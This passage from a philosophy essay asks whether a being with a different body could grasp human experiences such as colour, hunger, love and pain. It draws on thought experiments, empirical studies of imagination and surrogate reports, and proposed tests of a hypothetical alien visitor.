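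Lee imagines an alien species with two unfamiliar families of experience. One has exactly the same structure as human colour experience, while the other varies in seven ways. People who learnt this would not know what either was like, but they would know that the first was organised like colour and the second was richer. Such knowledge can correct mistakes. S.M., for example, would have learnt how arousing other people find fear if she had been given a description of where it lies among the emotions.

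Structure can sometimes help a being match its own experiences with human ones. The colour solid is lopsided because the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping the two would distort it. BonJour's Martian, who has human colour experiences when he listens to music, could ask people which colours look alike to them and use the lopsided shape to work out which of his experiences they call yellow. This would be a reasonable guess rather than the deduction BonJour demanded. But a being whose smells had the same lopsided structure could match them to colours equally well and still not know how yellow looks.

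A description of structure therefore conveys how experiences are related, and the hearer has to supply the experiences. A mind that had never had an experience could follow the mathematics, but it would have to borrow the concept of experience from others. Researchers would also have to discover the structure first. Lee doesn't think the structure follows from the physical facts about a creature, so they would have to infer it partly from what the creature says and does.

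Nagel was less pessimistic about this project than his reputation suggests. Commenting later on research into the experiences of bats and other animals, he denied ever holding that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat, and said the findings were exactly the kind he had envisioned.

### Red as an apple and a siren

Comparisons work best when the hearer has had an experience of the same kind. Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. Someone blind from birth has no similar colour to start from, so people often explain colour to them by comparing it to what they know through other senses.

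Wang and Chuo (2026), in *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, tried this with six young people who had been blind or almost blind from birth. The researchers paired each of nine colours with something to touch, something to smell and a sound. For red, the participants handled an apple, smelled it and heard a fire engine's siren. For grey, they handled a stone and heard an elephant. The participants then described each colour, and the researchers collected their adjectives. The objects tended to prompt words for taste and texture, such as "sweet" and "rough", while the sounds tended to prompt words for emotions, such as "scared".

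Fifteen participants, who had basic knowledge of colour, then rated how well they recognised each adjective as a description of its colour. "Emergency" and "happy" scored reliably above the middle of the scale for red, as did nine words for green, including "fresh" and "safe". Only "rare" did so for purple, and no word did for grey. The researchers made more than 100 of these comparisons, so a few results may be flukes.

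Despite the title, Wang and Chuo measured the participants' choice of words, not their perception of colour. They also didn't test what the participants already knew about colour, so the results can't show how much the participants learnt from the apple and the siren. Some of the words describe the object more than the colour. An apple is sweet whether it is red or yellow, so a person who links red with sweetness because of an apple has learnt about the fruit rather than the colour. Wang and Chuo warn that the interview group was small and that the participants in the two parts of the study differed in how much visual experience they had.

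Still, a blind person who compares red to a siren learns some of what people associate with red, though nothing about how it looks. People use red for warnings, and a red light is meant to catch attention, as a sudden loud noise does.

Comparisons may explain drives better than colours, because a drive has a pattern that creatures with different bodies could share. Suppose a visitor lives on sunlight and becomes restless and miserable during an eclipse. People could tell it that hunger is like the third hour of darkness, when it can think about little except where the light might be. It would then understand from its own experience why a hungry man is impatient with his children. A visitor that had never gone without sunlight could not use the comparison.

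### Imagining what one has never felt

Stories give a listener more to work with than comparisons do. A novel about a widow lets readers get used to her husband before he dies, so they can miss him too. A reader who has never lost anyone may cry at the funeral, and can use that reaction to imagine being the widow. A rational being that had never been attached to anyone could follow the plot, but it would not have that reaction to draw on.

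The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can imagine certain experiences they have not had, even when other humans have had them. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes her definition of an "epistemically transformative" experience as one that teaches a person something she could not have learnt without having that kind of experience. Paul's examples include tasting durian, a fruit unlike most others, and having a child. She thinks a childless woman cannot learn what becoming a parent will be like for her by talking to parents, reading about babies or looking after nephews. Paul's main concern was how anyone could choose rationally whether to have such an experience, but if she is right, stories would often fail to convey what an experience is like, even between people with the same kind of body.

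Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, argues that Paul underestimates imagination. People often work out what a new experience will be like by modifying old ones, which Kind calls "imaginative scaffolding". A woman who has hiked in the desert, for example, can imagine a trail she hasn't walked. Kind also doubts that anyone can say which experiences are too new to imagine. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives, but an experienced climber has already been cold, exhausted and in danger on other mountains. Even the taste of durian may have parts that a person could imagine one at a time.

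Kind mainly argues that imagining is a skill. The inventor Nikola Tesla said that he built and ran machines in his head before drawing anything, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin tested her designs for cattle equipment by picturing them in use. Most people can't do this, but that doesn't make it impossible. Kind once saw a street performer fold into a small glass box, which most people can't do either. She admits that before she had children she made little effort to imagine loving them. When she presented the paper, a few people in her audiences said they had seriously tried and had got it more or less right.

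Those reports are weaker evidence than Tesla's machines. Tesla could build a motor and see whether it ran, but a parent can only compare her love with her memory of what she imagined, and she may remember that as more accurate than it was. Kind also says she doesn't know whether someone who successfully imagines a new kind of love has the same feeling in imagination or something else. In *Learning to Imagine* (2022), she discusses what makes one act of imagining better than another and how people might train the skill.

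Kind is more cautious about Mary and about entirely new senses, such as a sense of magnetism, but she suggests one way Mary might succeed. Trained musicians can imagine an unfamiliar chord from its notes, although many untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound. Following Churchland, Kind wonders whether colours also have parts that people haven't learnt to notice. If they do, and Mary already knows those parts from seeing black, white and grey, she might be able to imagine red by combining them. Kind doesn't claim to have shown that Mary could.

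If Kind is right about love, whether the visitor can grasp it depends less on how strange its body is than on whether it has ever cared about anyone. A sphere that was devoted to another sphere might imagine parental love better than a human being who had never been fond of anybody. But a being that has never felt anything like affection cannot learn to imagine love through practice, because it has no similar feeling to start from.

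### Asking someone who was there

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has found that people can often predict their own enjoyment without imagining the event. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a short profile that included his height, home town and favourite film. The others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. After the date, each woman rated how much she had enjoyed it.

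The women who had seen only another woman's rating made much better predictions, with an average error 49% smaller than that of the women who had seen the photograph and profile, according to Time (2009). Yet 84% of the women thought that a profile would help them more than another woman's rating for predicting a date with a different man. Only 25 women made predictions, but a second experiment with 88 students had a similar result. The students predicted how they would feel if another student judged their personality unfavourably. Those who had read how one student felt after such a judgement made errors 63% smaller than those who had read descriptions of the personality types. According to a summary of a later National Science Foundation grant, the researchers replicated their results with a Korean sample and found strangers' reports as useful as friends' reports.

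Like the women, the visitor could use one woman's rating of 70 for her date to predict that the next woman would rate him at about 70, even if it had no idea what it is like to enjoy someone's company. So good predictions of how much people will enjoy something are not evidence of a felt grasp. The women who used the profile presumably knew what it was like to enjoy meeting someone, but they still made larger errors.

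The result is weaker evidence against Kind's view than it may seem. The profile gave the women little useful information, since a man's favourite film is almost no guide to whether he is good company for five minutes. They were also predicting how much they would enjoy the date, which is different from imagining what enjoyment is like. Someone who knows exactly how boredom feels can still be wrong about which parties will bore her.

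People can use someone else's rating of an experience to predict their own reaction because people are alike. Gilbert and colleagues remark that an alien who knew everything one human liked and disliked would know a great deal about the whole species. But the alien could not use that knowledge to predict its own reactions. If a hundred people told it that a hot bath was delightful, it would have excellent grounds to expect that the next person would enjoy one, but no grounds to expect that it would enjoy one itself.

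People also make less use of such reports than they should. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked students to imagine having a chronic illness and to predict how happy they would be after a year. One group learnt only that ten people with the illness rated their happiness at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. Another read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis, and a third got both. In the 591 answers analysed, predictions were closest to 6.5 among students who saw only the rating and furthest from it among those who read only the description. Even the students who saw only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients were. None of the students became ill, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the patients' average was a good guide to how the students would have felt.

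A visitor that couldn't imagine being a patient would have no mental picture of dialysis to distract it. It might therefore predict the patients' happiness better than the students did, while having a poorer sense of what being a patient felt like.

### Changing the being instead

If every explanation fails, someone could change the visitor. A surgeon might give it eyes, or a stomach that hurts when empty, or a human family could raise it. Showing Mary a tomato is a very mild version of this, since she already has eyes and only needs to see something red.

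Such changes might give the visitor what explanation could not, but they may leave the original question unanswered. Giving a being hunger doesn't show whether it could have fully grasped hunger without it, just as teaching someone Turkish doesn't show that she could have understood a Turkish joke without knowing the language. Nagel noted that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like. The resulting creature would know what it is like to be a bat, but it would no longer be human.

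Whether a change in the being spoils the answer depends on which difference the question is about. Raising a sphere among competitive humans is a fair way to find out whether a being with a different body can grasp ambition, since the sphere might come to care about rank and still be a sphere. But the same upbringing can't show whether a being that doesn't care about rank can grasp ambition, because a sphere that came to care about rank would no longer be such a being.

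Temporary changes are harder to classify. Suppose the surgeon gives the visitor a human stomach for a week, during which it feels hungry, and then removes the stomach. The visitor's body once again cannot be hungry, but the visitor remembers being hungry and so has a felt grasp of hunger. A being with its present body can therefore have that grasp, though it could not get it without temporarily having a different body.

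People who lose their sight as adults are in a similar position. Hardly anyone would say that they lose the concept of red as soon as they go blind, but their grasp of it may fade. The theologian John Hull, who went blind in middle age, wrote that within a few years he was losing his visual memories and could no longer picture faces. The visitor's memory of hunger might fade in the same way, especially if remembering a feeling requires some of the same mechanisms as having it.

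There is also no sharp line between explaining something to a being and changing it. A person can learn to detect walls by clicking her tongue, as some blind people do, and weeks of practice will change her brain. But she uses the ears she already has, and a teacher can talk her through it. It seems reasonable to call this teaching, and to reserve "alteration" for cases where someone has to supply a sense or a drive that practice could not produce.

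### How one could test the visitor

Suppose people have explained cowardice, ambition, pain and red to the visitor as well as they can, and it answers every question correctly. They still want to know whether it has more than a detached understanding.

The visitor's ability to extend a concept unaided is the easiest part to test. Researchers could cut the visitor off from human news for a year, then describe things people had done for the first time that year and ask which were cowardly. They would ask several hundred people the same question, choosing people who hadn't discussed the cases. The visitor would pass if it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers should also ask which of its answers it would defend if most people disagreed, and why. A visitor that was only predicting other people's verdicts would have no reason to defend its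 own answers. The same test would suit a language model if the cases were more recent than its training text.

To test motivational pull, the researchers would have to watch what the visitor does when acting on the concept means giving something up, and rule out other motives. A visitor that walks round thin ice may only want to stay intact, as Irene did before she had ever felt fear. Ambition is easier to isolate. The researchers could leave a ranking of all the cave maps for the visitor to find by chance, and see whether it gave up rest to improve its place when nothing else depended on the result. For pain, they could see what it would give up to avoid a second injury that would do no lasting damage, and compare it with a patient with pain asymbolia, who might give up nothing.

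Lewis's three abilities (imagining, recognising and remembering an experience) suggest tests of the felt grasp. If the visitor can feel fear, the researchers could frighten it without warning, give it several other unfamiliar experiences the same day, and ask which one was fear. They would have to stop it from examining its own nervous system, because it could use that to identify fear, as Mary could. Failure would not prove much, because Marianna failed a similar test with blue. If the visitor cannot feel fear, the researchers cannot run the test.

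The ability to imagine an experience is the hardest to test, because the visitor could answer most questions about it from what it has read. Danziger's clips of injured people who showed no reaction are a good basis for a test, because they offer few clues. But a visitor that had studied enough ratings of such clips could learn to rate new ones, much as a language model did with words. Researchers would therefore need questions of a kind that nobody had collected answers to, such as which of two unfamiliar injuries would make it harder to follow a conversation.

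A clever enough visitor might still get these right by reasoning from the structure of pain and the anatomy of the injuries. The researchers could then examine its history and construction to learn whether it had ever been in a state it was desperate to end, and whether anything like that state recurred, more faintly, when it watched the clips.
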